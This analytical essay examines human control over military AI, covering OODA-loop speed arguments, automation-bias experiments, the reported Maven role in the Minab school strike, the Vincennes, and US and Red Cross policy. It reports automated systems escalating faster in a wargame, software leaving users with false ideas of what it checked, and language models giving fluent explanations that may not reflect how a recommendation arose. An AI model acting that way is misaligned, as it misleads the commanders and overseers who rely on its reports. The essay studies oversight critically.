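Such accidents still happen. In December 2024, the US cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Seck reports in *Five minutes of chaos* that Navy investigators blamed a rapid series of missteps, after a long pattern of rushed training and equipment failures.

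### Does the faster side win?

The Tornado case counts against the first premise, since a slower crew would probably have made the better decision. It does not refute the premise, because a crew that hesitated before a real anti-radiation missile might have died, but it shows that the value of speed depends on whether the crew understands the situation correctly. Boyd thought orientation shaped everything else in the loop, and a side that cycles quickly with a mistaken orientation will mostly make bad decisions sooner.

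Boyd recommended a faster tempo than the adversary's, but he said it would be "better yet" to get inside the adversary's cycle.

Simpson, El Sawah and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, read Boyd as holding that the faster side wins if all else is equal. That qualification makes the premise more plausible, but the premise no longer supports removing people from the cycle, because removing them changes more than speed. For example, it also changes how well the system copes with events its designers never imagined.

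Berndt Brehmer thought that Boyd's cycle was not truly a loop and that it made speed look more important than it is. Simpson and colleagues explain that the OODA loop leaves out the commander's overall concept, planning, a criterion for stopping, and the delays in the system, all of which a headquarters must take into account. Brehmer's replacement, the dynamic OODA loop, makes the functions of command explicit and includes the delays.

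Those delays can make a faster decision almost useless. Suppose a tank battalion needs 20 minutes to get a picture of the enemy, 10 minutes for its commander to decide, three hours to move and half an hour to report the result. A computer that decides instantly would shorten this four-hour cycle by only about 4%. Saving the commander's 10 minutes would matter much more if the other steps took seconds.

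Many military decisions are more like the battalion's than the missile crew's. If a division needs 12 hours to plan an operation, as in Storr's example, there is no need to remove the general to save seconds. Decisions such as whether to bomb a bridge tomorrow, or whether to treat a border incident as an attack, seldom have a deadline as short as the missile crew's. The second premise can therefore be true, as it is for calculating an interception, while the third has little practical importance.

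In *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, Daniels (2021) adds that timing differs from speed. The best moment to act is when the opponent is most vulnerable, and a force that rushes through its own cycle may lose touch with what the opponent is doing. He also cites a 2020 RAND Corporation wargame in which decisions at machine speed led to quicker escalation. The machines were worse than people might have been at responding to signals that the other side wanted to de-escalate. One wargame cannot establish how a real crisis would go, but this one illustrates a benefit of delay that the argument for speed omits, which is that it gives an opponent who wants to back down time to show it.

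### White's "Predict-Act"

In *Untying the OODA Loop* (August 2026), Sam White, deputy director of a strategy centre at the US Army War College, takes up the Air Force's image of a loop that becomes an arrow. White thinks the armed forces are already making this change, often without noticing, and describes three stages of it.

First, machines merge observing and orienting into recognition. An F-35 fighter combines its radar, cameras and data links into one picture on the pilot's visor, so the pilot doesn't have to assemble it. Next, recognition becomes anticipation. Drone swarms in Ukraine reassign their roles in expectation of jamming. Finally, anticipation and decision merge into prediction. The system calculates what will happen, gives the prediction a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold. Somebody has chosen the conditions for acting in advance, so nobody decides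 at the time.

White calls this "Predict-Act" and sees it as a change in how a side tries to win. Boyd's fighter gives the enemy more than he can keep up with, whereas a Predict-Act system tries to predict the enemy's move and prevent it, and may do so without any explanation of why the enemy would make that move.

White's evidence that such systems are already in service is weaker than his warning. His main examples are air defences such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which extrapolate the path of a missile already in flight to predict where it will be a few seconds later. Predicting that a neighbour's army is about to attack means forecasting a choice that the neighbour may not have made and can still change. An error in that forecast can start a war, whereas an error in tracking a missile wastes an interceptor or hits the wrong aircraft.

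White worries first about deception. Boyd's followers saw value in a slower side tricking a faster one into a quick decision, and a system that acts when its confidence score passes a threshold is a tempting target. An enemy who learns which signals raise the score can supply them and provoke an attack at a time of their choosing. Predictions learned from past data are also unreliable for unprecedented events, and a creative opponent will look for such events.

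In a reply beneath White's article, Bill Ault objects that the confidence score is not neutral, because it reflects training data, labels and assumptions about the enemy that people chose months or years earlier. In Boyd's terms, the machine's orientation is largely settled before it is deployed. Much the same thing went wrong with the Patriot's broad description of an anti-radiation missile, although those criteria were programmed rather than learned.

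The other worry is that two fast systems may react to each other. On 6 May 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another helped erase roughly a trillion dollars in American share value within minutes. White imagines the same thing between nuclear-armed states, in which a sensor glitch on one side triggers a pre-emptive move and that move triggers the other side's system.

Connecting the systems also makes a false start more likely. Suppose two rivals each have a system that wrongly triggers on one day in 1,000, independently of the other. If either error sets off both systems, the chance of at least one exchange within a year is about 52%. Unlike a fall in share prices, deaths from a missile strike cannot be reversed.

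White would keep these systems. He wants commanders to demand near-certainty in a tense stand-off, accept less in fast defensive fighting, and make restraint the default response to doubt. Specialist teams would try to fool their own side's software, and staff would sometimes have to reconstruct by hand the reasoning behind a machine's plan. Limits set before use would then replace much of what a person in the loop does now.

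The last of these measures addresses a more gradual danger. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that a commander's intuition develops through practice and that reliance on AI erodes it. If they are right, removing people from quick decisions could weaken the judgment they need for slower ones.

### Mass attacks and "super OODA loops"

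Defenders of automation have a strong argument when many missiles arrive at once. In June 2025, a small crew stayed behind at Al Udeid, an almost empty American air base in Qatar, to defend it against Iranian ballistic missiles. According to The War Zone's *Largest Patriot Missile Salvo In U.S. Military History* (2025), the attack prompted the largest single launch of Patriot interceptors in U.S. history. In such a raid, the attacker determines how much time the defenders have. A defender who insists on a separate, careful decision for each missile will run out of time, as the operator facing ten missiles did, and the people under the missiles will suffer for the delay.

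Sharkey's objections to a short veto period are also weaker when the target is a missile rather than a person. The case for automatic fire therefore depends mainly on how well the machine can tell a missile from an aircraft, and on keeping friendly aircraft away.

Michael Raska extends the reply beyond missile defence in a January 2025 commentary for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. He forecasts that within two decades AI will run "super OODA loops" far faster than people can respond. Machines would anticipate an enemy's actions, adapt to its tactics and handle the fastest tasks, such as intercepting hypersonic missiles, under protocols people had set beforehand. Squadrons of uncrewed aircraft would manoeuvre before an opponent could detect them and respond. Raska concedes that such systems might mistake civilians for a threat, that enemies could feed them false data,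 and that nobody has settled who would be accountable for their errors.

Raska's best present-day example supports a narrower claim, that AI can greatly speed up observation while leaving the commander in place. In Ukraine, he writes, AI sorts in seconds through drone footage that would take people hours to review, and flags targets for commanders. If the software saves three hours, a commander could spend ten minutes checking the target and still act far sooner than before. But commanders may not do this, because an army racing its opponent may use every minute saved to attack something else.

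Advocates can answer that the opponent might not spend the ten minutes. If one side removes its people and gains an advantage, the other will feel it has to follow. This is probably the most powerful form of the pressure, since it works even on commanders who would rather keep a person in the loop. But the argument applies only where those ten minutes would change the outcome. The tank battalion's drive still takes three hours however fast the enemy's computer is, and copying an enemy does little good if its machines fire at decoys.

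The Defense Science Board expected future wars to be harder on Patriot crews than Iraq had been, with missiles and enemy aircraft arriving together, but it still asked for more oversight by operators. This makes sense against a mixed raid, because the computer's most dangerous mistake is to confuse missiles with aircraft.

Human control need not mean approving every shot. A battery might face only friendly aircraft all afternoon and a salvo of missiles at night. Its commander could require approval for each launch in the afternoon and allow automatic fire once other sensors had confirmed the raid. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's Patriot with Aegis, the Navy's air-defence system, and draws a similar lesson, that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways. The battery's commander would have hours to choose the afternoon's setting, but perhaps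 only a minute to recognise that the night's raid had begun.

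## When the machine supplies the picture and the human decides

The battery's commander would learn of the raid from a screen, and software would have assembled most of what it showed. Such software is a decision-support system, which collects, interprets or ranks information for a person who formally makes the decision. It does most of the observing and much of the orienting, and the person decides and acts.

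Where people use a system like this to choose targets, a human is formally in the loop. However, witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Johnson's argument

Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, gives this worry a basis in Boyd's theory. Johnson, then a lecturer in strategic studies at the University of Aberdeen, ranges over chaos theory, Clausewitz and the training of junior officers. The steps that bear on approval are scattered through the article, but they fit together like this:

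1. Observations mean little until someone interprets them, the work Boyd called orientation.
2. A decision-support system does much of that interpreting, and it selects what the person sees.
3. People under stress and short of time tend to defer to a machine's judgement.
4. War keeps producing situations that the machine's data do not cover, and the machine lacks the human abilities needed to cope with them. Its picture will therefore sometimes be badly wrong.
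5. So a person may approve a terrible mistake without ever having had a real chance to notice it, and formal approval is not enough for control.

The first premise comes from Boyd. If he was right, whoever does the orienting influences everything that follows, including a decision that formally belongs to someone else.

Johnson draws on the AI researcher Stuart Russell for the second premise. An AI system gains "power" over people's "cognitive intake" by choosing which data they see and not disclosing what it has left out. An officer can use her veto only if something gives her a reason to. The officer who chose among three addresses had the authority to refuse them all, but nothing on her screen would have shown that one was a school.

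Johnson also notes that people lose some understanding when these systems save them effort. The systems' main attraction is that they spare busy people from reading everything, but an officer who has not read the reports does not know what was in them. Designers can choose which details to show her, but they can't show all of them and still save her time.

The third premise describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Johnson's example is a "digital triage assistant" that a NATO command was developing with a team at Johns Hopkins University. It would recommend which of the wounded to treat first when there are too many to treat at once. He asks whether soldiers during an attack would follow the algorithm even when what they could see suggested otherwise. A medic can at least look at the patient, while an officer reviewing a distant target often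 has only the picture on the screen.

The second and third premises call for different remedies. Training might teach an officer to take contrary evidence seriously, but it won't help if that evidence never reaches her.

Johnson doubts that a boundary between machine predictions and human judgements, meant to protect the human's role, will hold. Target lists illustrate the problem. Saying that a building is probably a command post is a prediction, but ranking it ninth on the list also involves a view about how much its destruction is worth compared with other possible targets. An officer who works down the list from the top has let the software make part of her judgement, although nobody decided that it should.

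Johnson expects problems for both junior officers and generals. Junior officers would have to judge the reliability of algorithms during a battle, on top of their other work. Generals with a live view of the same battle would be tempted to run it from headquarters, leaving junior officers little practice at deciding for themselves. Either problem would weaken the shared outlook that Boyd wanted between commanders and their subordinates.

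Near the end, Johnson asks, without answering, how much more human agency there is in a decision based on data that AI has mined and interpreted than in one that a machine carries out alone. There is surely some more, since an officer can delay, ask for a newer photograph or refuse, and a court can later ask her why she didn't. The premises support the claim that human approval is insufficient, but not that it is worthless. Johnson does not want to abolish it, and he thinks the spread of AI makes human involvement more important at every level of command.

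### What AI could not do in 2022

The fourth premise has held up worst since Johnson's article appeared in July 2022, four months before the release of ChatGPT. He wrote that humans, unlike machines, can reason to the best explanation of puzzling evidence, reflect on their own thinking, and think laterally in new situations. AI did well at routine tasks and at games with fixed rules, such as StarCraft II and simulated dogfights, but he called several of its failings structural.

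This is out of date as a general account of what machines can do. AI models now prove mathematical conjectures that specialists had failed to prove for decades, sometimes with constructions nobody had thought of, and they complete software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. A year ago, *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) already described a gold medal at an international programming contest as the kind of result people no longer found remarkable.

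Some of the problems Johnson described are shortages of evidence, which would hamper a brilliant human analyst as well as a machine, however capable. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so a system that advises on such a war must learn from simulations. Enemies plant false evidence. An officer may not find out for months whether the software identified a building correctly, whereas a mathematician can check a proof and a programmer can run the code.

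The conclusion therefore follows from a weaker premise than Johnson's, that the machine's picture will sometimes be wrong in ways its user cannot see. That premise is much harder to deny.

According to Pentagon figures first published in 2024 and repeated by Air Force Times, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In conditions such as bad weather, Maven was correct less than 30% of the time. These figures describe software that is at least two years old, so they may not reflect current performance.

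Better software does not by itself solve the problem, because people check a machine less after they have seen it succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that a system recommends 1,000 targets and 4% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch half of the errors, 20 wrong targets get through. A new version makes half as many errors, but the reviewers trust it more and catch only a quarter of them, so 15 wrong targets get through. The software's errors have fallen by half, but the number that get past review has fallen by only a quarter. If the new version also produces 2,000 recommendations instead of 1,000, 30 wrong targets get through.

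### Experiments on deference

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people defer to a machine. In their preregistered experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries had to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. The researchers also varied how they described the adviser's reliability.

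People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they know.

This implies that a short introductory course might make matters worse for an army by moving soldiers from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, with no lives at stake. Trained officers might do better, or they might do worse with a superior waiting for an answer.

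*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes a study in which participants imagined controlling an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilian allies, then had to say which kind a particular target was and whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could reconsider. Participants reversed their choices in well over half of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

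People who see an image only briefly are unsure what they saw, so it is reasonable for them to consider a second opinion that they have no reason to think is random. The experiment's results probably overstate how much people would defer when they have a clear view and plenty of time, but they seem a fair warning about ambiguous images viewed in a hurry, which are common in war.

Expertise gives only partial protection against bad advice from a machine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73%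 for diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 85% for the others. Because every doctor had AI advice, the trial compares the effects of bad and good advice, and doesn't show whether doctors would do better with none.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), the review by Vaccaro and colleagues cited earlier, pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone, though they still did better than people alone.

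The average hides an important division. When people were better than the AI at a task, adding the AI helped. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results worse. Two of the experiments show the pattern:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine. With the hotel reviews, people did barely better than chance, so they had little basis for deciding when to overrule the machine.

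The experiments show that nobody should assume a human improves the answer just by being there. An advocate of autonomous weapons could argue that as AI improves, more tasks will resemble the hotel reviews, and a human who approves each decision will lower average accuracy. That may well be true, but average accuracy counts every mistake equally, and an army might reasonably accept a few more missed rocket launchers in exchange for one fewer bombed hospital. People also want a human to approve attacks for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as having someone who can call off the whole operation.

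### Maven and the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the death toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that at least 123 children were killed. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, according to the television station KEYT.

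The attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in those first 24 hours, and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Albergotti (2026) explains in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that Maven combines satellite images, radar and intelligence reports in one program. It can suggest targets, help staff rank them, and recommend munitions. Language models such as Anthropic's Claude scan and summarise documents for it.

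The mistake at Minab was years old by then. The school's site was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards base, and The New York Times (2026) found that the school building was fenced off from the base sometime between 2013 and 2016. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. According to Torpey's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the military's main targeting database. That database continued to list the compound as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff fed the record into Maven along with many others, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

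Who or what is to blame depends partly on which step one looks at. In March, former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign told Albergotti that human analysts were to blame. They said that Minab would have been a "deliberate" target, from a list that the military had compiled over decades and its lawyers had examined, and that people would have looked at it again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. They thought AI would have been less likely to make this error, because comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

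By September, officials who had taken part in an unreleased Pentagon review were describing three failures to Bloomberg: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and too much reliance on Maven. Some of Maven's users had expected it to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is not clear why. The officials also said the pace of the first day left less time for extra checks.

These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. Human analysts failed to correct the record, and other people later trusted software to detect the uncorrected error. Albergotti was right that the original error was human, but too quick to conclude that early suspicion of AI "turned out to be wrong".

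A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Nothing made public so far contradicts this, if "at fault" means that the program malfunctioned. But software can work as intended and still leave its users with a false idea of what it has checked. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. These have reportedly caught some anomalies already, so the missing check was feasible, at least in some form.

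There is also evidence of warnings. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The alerts were in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. It is unclear how this fits with users who were waiting for Maven to warn them. Perhaps one system gave warnings and another did not, or the people who dismissed the alerts were not the people who relied on Maven.

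If no warning reached the people who approved the strike, Minab is a good example of Johnson's second premise, in which a person has authority but not the relevant fact. If they saw a warning and went ahead anyway, that would be a failure of discipline, or of commanders who demanded too much too quickly, and a better display would not have prevented it.

Some checks unrelated to software had also weakened. Torpey reports that the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm had shrunk by about 90% in recent years, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command, which ran the war, had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

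### How long did anyone look?

Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told Newsweek that the time military operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small". He gave no figure. In a hypothetical case, a single reviewer working through 1,000 targets one at a time for 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each.

But nobody has reported that one person reviewed them all, or that the reviews took place that day. Other assumptions give very different answers:

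| Reviewers at work at any moment | Period of review | Time per target, if one person reviews each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 24 hours of the strikes | 86 seconds |
| 10 | The 24 hours of the strikes | 14 minutes |
| 10 | The 48 hours before | 29 minutes |
| 50 | The 48 hours before | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The list had also existed for years, so some targets may have had days of attention and others almost none. Any conclusion about haste would depend on how many people reviewed the Minab record, when, for how long, and what they could see, and none of this is public.

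Time alone would not have been enough, as it was not for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. A reviewer could have studied the old photograph and the old label for two hours without finding the school, but might have found it in 30 seconds on Google Maps.

The Pentagon has released very little. According to Torpey, some of its personnel knew within hours that the United States had hit the school. KEYT reports that investigators submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that an official said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. In early July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the administration had not directly accepted blame or formally released any findings. That month, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release them (Stewart and Ali, 2026). The findings were still unpublished when O'Connor wrote on 26 November.

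The available information about Maven's part therefore comes from unnamed officials, some of whom may have reason to prefer one explanation over another. The UN fact-finding mission on Iran nonetheless reported in September that there were "reasonable grounds" to believe the United States had committed war crimes, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military objective. People bear that legal duty regardless of what their software flags.

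### The *Vincennes*

People can also orient wrongly, so Minab is not a reason to have them do all the orienting themselves. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an attacking F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

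The picture from the ship's Aegis system was largely accurate. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found from the recorded data that the airliner had been climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification code, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. One operator had briefly read a military code, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment was still receiving signals from the airfield after the airliner had moved away.

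After that report, the crew came to believe the aircraft was an F-14. The inquiry concluded that a crew member relaying information about the aircraft seemed to have unconsciously distorted it to fit what he already believed, which the inquiry called "scenario fulfillment". The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The inquiry thought he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data from the ship's own system.

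This is an example of what Boyd called orientation. The crew were in a gunfight, and they knew that F-14s operated from Bandar Abbas and that a year earlier an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the *Stark*, killing 37 sailors. Their experience shaped what they expected, and some of them then saw what they expected to see. Johnson thinks that experience, culture and emotion give people "a sporting chance" of clear-eyed judgement in the confusion of war. But they can also make people very confident in a wrong judgement.

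The machine's design also contributed to the error. The large displays in front of the captain did not show altitude. In the middle of a battle, someone had to read it from a smaller screen and compare successive figures to work out whether the aircraft was climbing. The data were correct, but the way the system presented them made them easy to misread. A more capable decision aid that displayed the word "climbing" might have saved 290 lives by doing a little more of the crew's orienting for them.

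People seem to have trusted a false picture at Minab, whereas those on the *Vincennes* overrode a true one. They could have caught the first mistake by checking a map website and the second by checking a column of altitude figures. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* advises that human analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendations. This is good advice but very hard to follow, because a false recommendation and a true one may look the same on the screen. An analyst needs to check the recommendation against a source other than the record that produced it.

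### Pictures made by other people

Commanders have always relied on pictures of the battlefield that other people made. Napoleon did not draw his own maps or count the enemy himself. A general in 1944 saw the front through reports that had passed through several headquarters, each of which left things out. If relying on such a picture means that a commander lacks control, hardly any commander has ever had control.

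Kahn writes that requiring human control has never been standard practice when people delegate to tools, and that it sometimes does harm. Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during catapult launches from a carrier, because the computer sets the safest angle for the climb and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely. She thinks the phrase "human-in-the-loop" gives people a false sense of security, and that the real danger is how they use and over-rely on these systems.

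The catapult is a good example of justified trust. Everyone agrees on what a good launch is, each launch works or fails within seconds in full view of the ship, and the Navy can learn from every failure. Targeting lacks such a clear standard and such quick feedback. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that in his experience such harm "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He cares less about whether a human or a machine decides than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards.

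Few people have checked whether AI targeting spares civilians, as its supporters often say it will. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm increased after its introduction. This doesn't show that the software caused the increase, since other things about a campaign can change at the same time, but supporters would need evidence of a reduction to support their claim.

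In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) replies to the historical objection. With a few exceptions, such as automated air defences, earlier technology improved the information given to a person, who still reached a conclusion at human speed. Armies built their methods of oversight around that speed. AI, he writes, produces the conclusion itself, faster than anyone can question it.

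The first half of this reply seems overstated. An intelligence officer who brings a general one recommended target has also reached a verdict, and the general may sign it without a question. Human staffs can produce nearly the same disaster as Minab without the software. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that the CIA had picked the wrong building while trying to target a Yugoslav arms agency, and that the databases meant to catch such errors still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer who doubted the target had tried to warn colleagues, without success.

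Speed and volume are a better basis for the distinction. When a staff takes a day to prepare a target, somebody might raise a doubt in that time. Maven reportedly cut work on target lists from hours to minutes, and those hours had included some checking, much of it probably unplanned. Feldstein adds that when software does much of the work of combining intelligence, a single design flaw can have outsized effects. Ten analysts will make different kinds of mistakes, but one program applied to a thousand records may repeat the same mistake wherever the same conditions occur.

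A commander can also ask a captain "How do you know?", and the captain may admit that the photograph is eight years old. A language model can answer the same question fluently, but the answer comes from the system being questioned and may be a plausible explanation rather than a record of how the recommendation arose. Designers can help by attaching the date and source of every item to a recommendation, which human staffs have not always done.

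Summers wants to keep the technology. He thinks Western armies cannot maintain their present form of human oversight at machine speed, so they should redesign that oversight and use the same technology to improve it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes one such proposal, in which automated comparisons with public services like Google Maps would flag anomalies for a person to review. That kind of check would have been simple at Minab.

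Someone would still have to decide whether a lawful strike is wise, and no database contains the answer. Summers explains that under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser asks whether they should. A lawful strike may turn a neutral country into an enemy, or lose the trust of the villagers who supply the best intelligence. An officer can weigh these risks only if she knows about them. If the software has reduced the target to an address and a score, somebody has to tell her about the risks before she is asked to approve it.

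## How laws and policies define human control

An officer who approves an address and a score gives final approval for an attack but may have very little control over it. American diplomats conceded this at UN talks on autonomous weapons, saying that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve whatever strikes the weapon recommends would exercise "little, if any, judgment". *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes this statement and the sentence that followed it, "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation".

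On this view, taking part in a weapon's cycle is neither sufficient for controlling it nor always necessary. People do something like controlling a machine without taking part in its cycle whenever they set limits on it and leave it to run.

### Control before the cycle starts

Suppose a commander wants to stop tanks from crossing a valley at night. She has a drone that finds and attacks targets by itself. Before launching it, she restricts it to tanks, to four square kilometres that most civilians have left, and to one hour, after which it must land. She won't approve or even see its shots, but she has already decided much of what it can hit.

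Upstream control is the influence people have before a decision cycle starts, through design, testing, rules and limits on use. White's proposal that commanders set confidence thresholds in advance is an example.

The effects of the commander's limits multiply. Suppose *r* civilian lorries enter each square kilometre every hour, the drone watches *A* square kilometres for *t* hours, and it mistakes a fraction *p* of the lorries for targets. If it has enough ammunition, it will on average attack *r* × *A* × *t* × *p* lorries by mistake. The figures below are invented and assume that one lorry enters each square kilometre every two hours.

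| Limits | Lorries that enter | Share mistaken for targets | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks only, 4 km², 1 hour | 2 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.002 |
| Tanks only, 4 km², 24 hours | 48 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.048 |
| Tanks only, 100 km², 24 hours | 1,200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 |
| Any military vehicle, 100 km², 24 hours | 1,200 | 1 in 100 | 12 |

The human is out of the loop in every row, yet the loosest limits lead to 6,000 times as many mistakes as the tightest.

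The weakness of upstream control is that the commander has to forecast *r* and *p*. If refugees take the valley road that night, *r* rises, and nobody who sees them can stop the drone. Limits can also be so loose that they barely constrain the weapon. Whoever buries a landmine chooses its place and purpose, but the mine has no time limit, and its target is whatever steps on it.

Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish direct control, an operator's power to override a machine, from indirect control, the trust people can have in the machine's performance. U.S. government departments combine the two differently. In its 2018 guidance on self-driving cars, the Department of Transportation stopped assuming that a car needs a human driver, while the Pentagon's policy on weapons still refers to human judgment.

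### Directive 3000.09

That policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that defines autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires a weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force, but it does not require a human in the loop. American officials have explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. The judgment may concern how, when, where and why to use a weapon, so the commander in the valley could exercise it before the drone takes off.

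The United States has avoided the word "control" because, as Firlej and Taeihagh explain, it could imply that a weapon needs constant human input. But in May 2024, the United States told the UN that the key issue was ensuring that machines "help effectuate the intention of commanders", and DiNapoli asks how a state could ensure that except through control. The question is fair, but diplomats have a reason to care about the wording. If a treaty required "control" rather than "judgment", other states could more easily argue that it outlawed any missile that nobody can recall after launch.

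Much of the directive concerns procedure. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before forces field them. Developers have to test a weapon under realistic conditions and give it an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks, as the Phalanx does. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

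The White House memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive passed on 3 September 2026. There is no public sign of a new version, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. An update may reflect the memorandum's requirement that AI in national security be "controllable", which it defines as people being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. The definition does not require prior approval, so someone on the loop could exercise this control, and perhaps so could someone who reads the results the next morning.

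The memorandum also affects who may exercise upstream control. Early in 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. A supplier's refusal is a limit set before use, like the commander's time limit. The Pentagon rejected the company's terms on 27 February. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) interpreted the rejection as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, and it keeps responsibility with the chain of command. This is defensible, since voters can remove a president but not a company's board, but it leaves the Pentagon as the main judge of its own limits.

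A larger gap concerns software that recommends targets. DiNapoli describes three programs that the US Army tried out in 2020. TITAN gathered and enriched data from many sources, Prometheus recognised threats and worked out their coordinates, and FIRESTORM matched targets to weapons. Together they did most of the observing and orienting and some of the deciding. But none of them is a weapon, as the Army lawyer Michael Meier pointed out, so the directive does not cover them. For the same reason, it would not cover the software that gave the officer her three addresses.

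A House committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would address this gap by making the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's version would put the requirement for human judgment into law, so a president could not change it by memorandum, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further, proposing to treat the software that merges sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring systems like Maven under the directive, but the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" would still not specify how long an officer must look at a target.

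### The Red Cross and the UN draft

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, focuses on two functions, selecting a target and applying force to it. Its 2021 position defines a weapon as autonomous if, after a person activates it, its sensors trigger a strike against anything that fits a general "target profile". The user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The definition does not depend on the machine's intelligence, so it covers a mine, which is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, but not a drone that flies itself across a continent and waits for someone to name a target.

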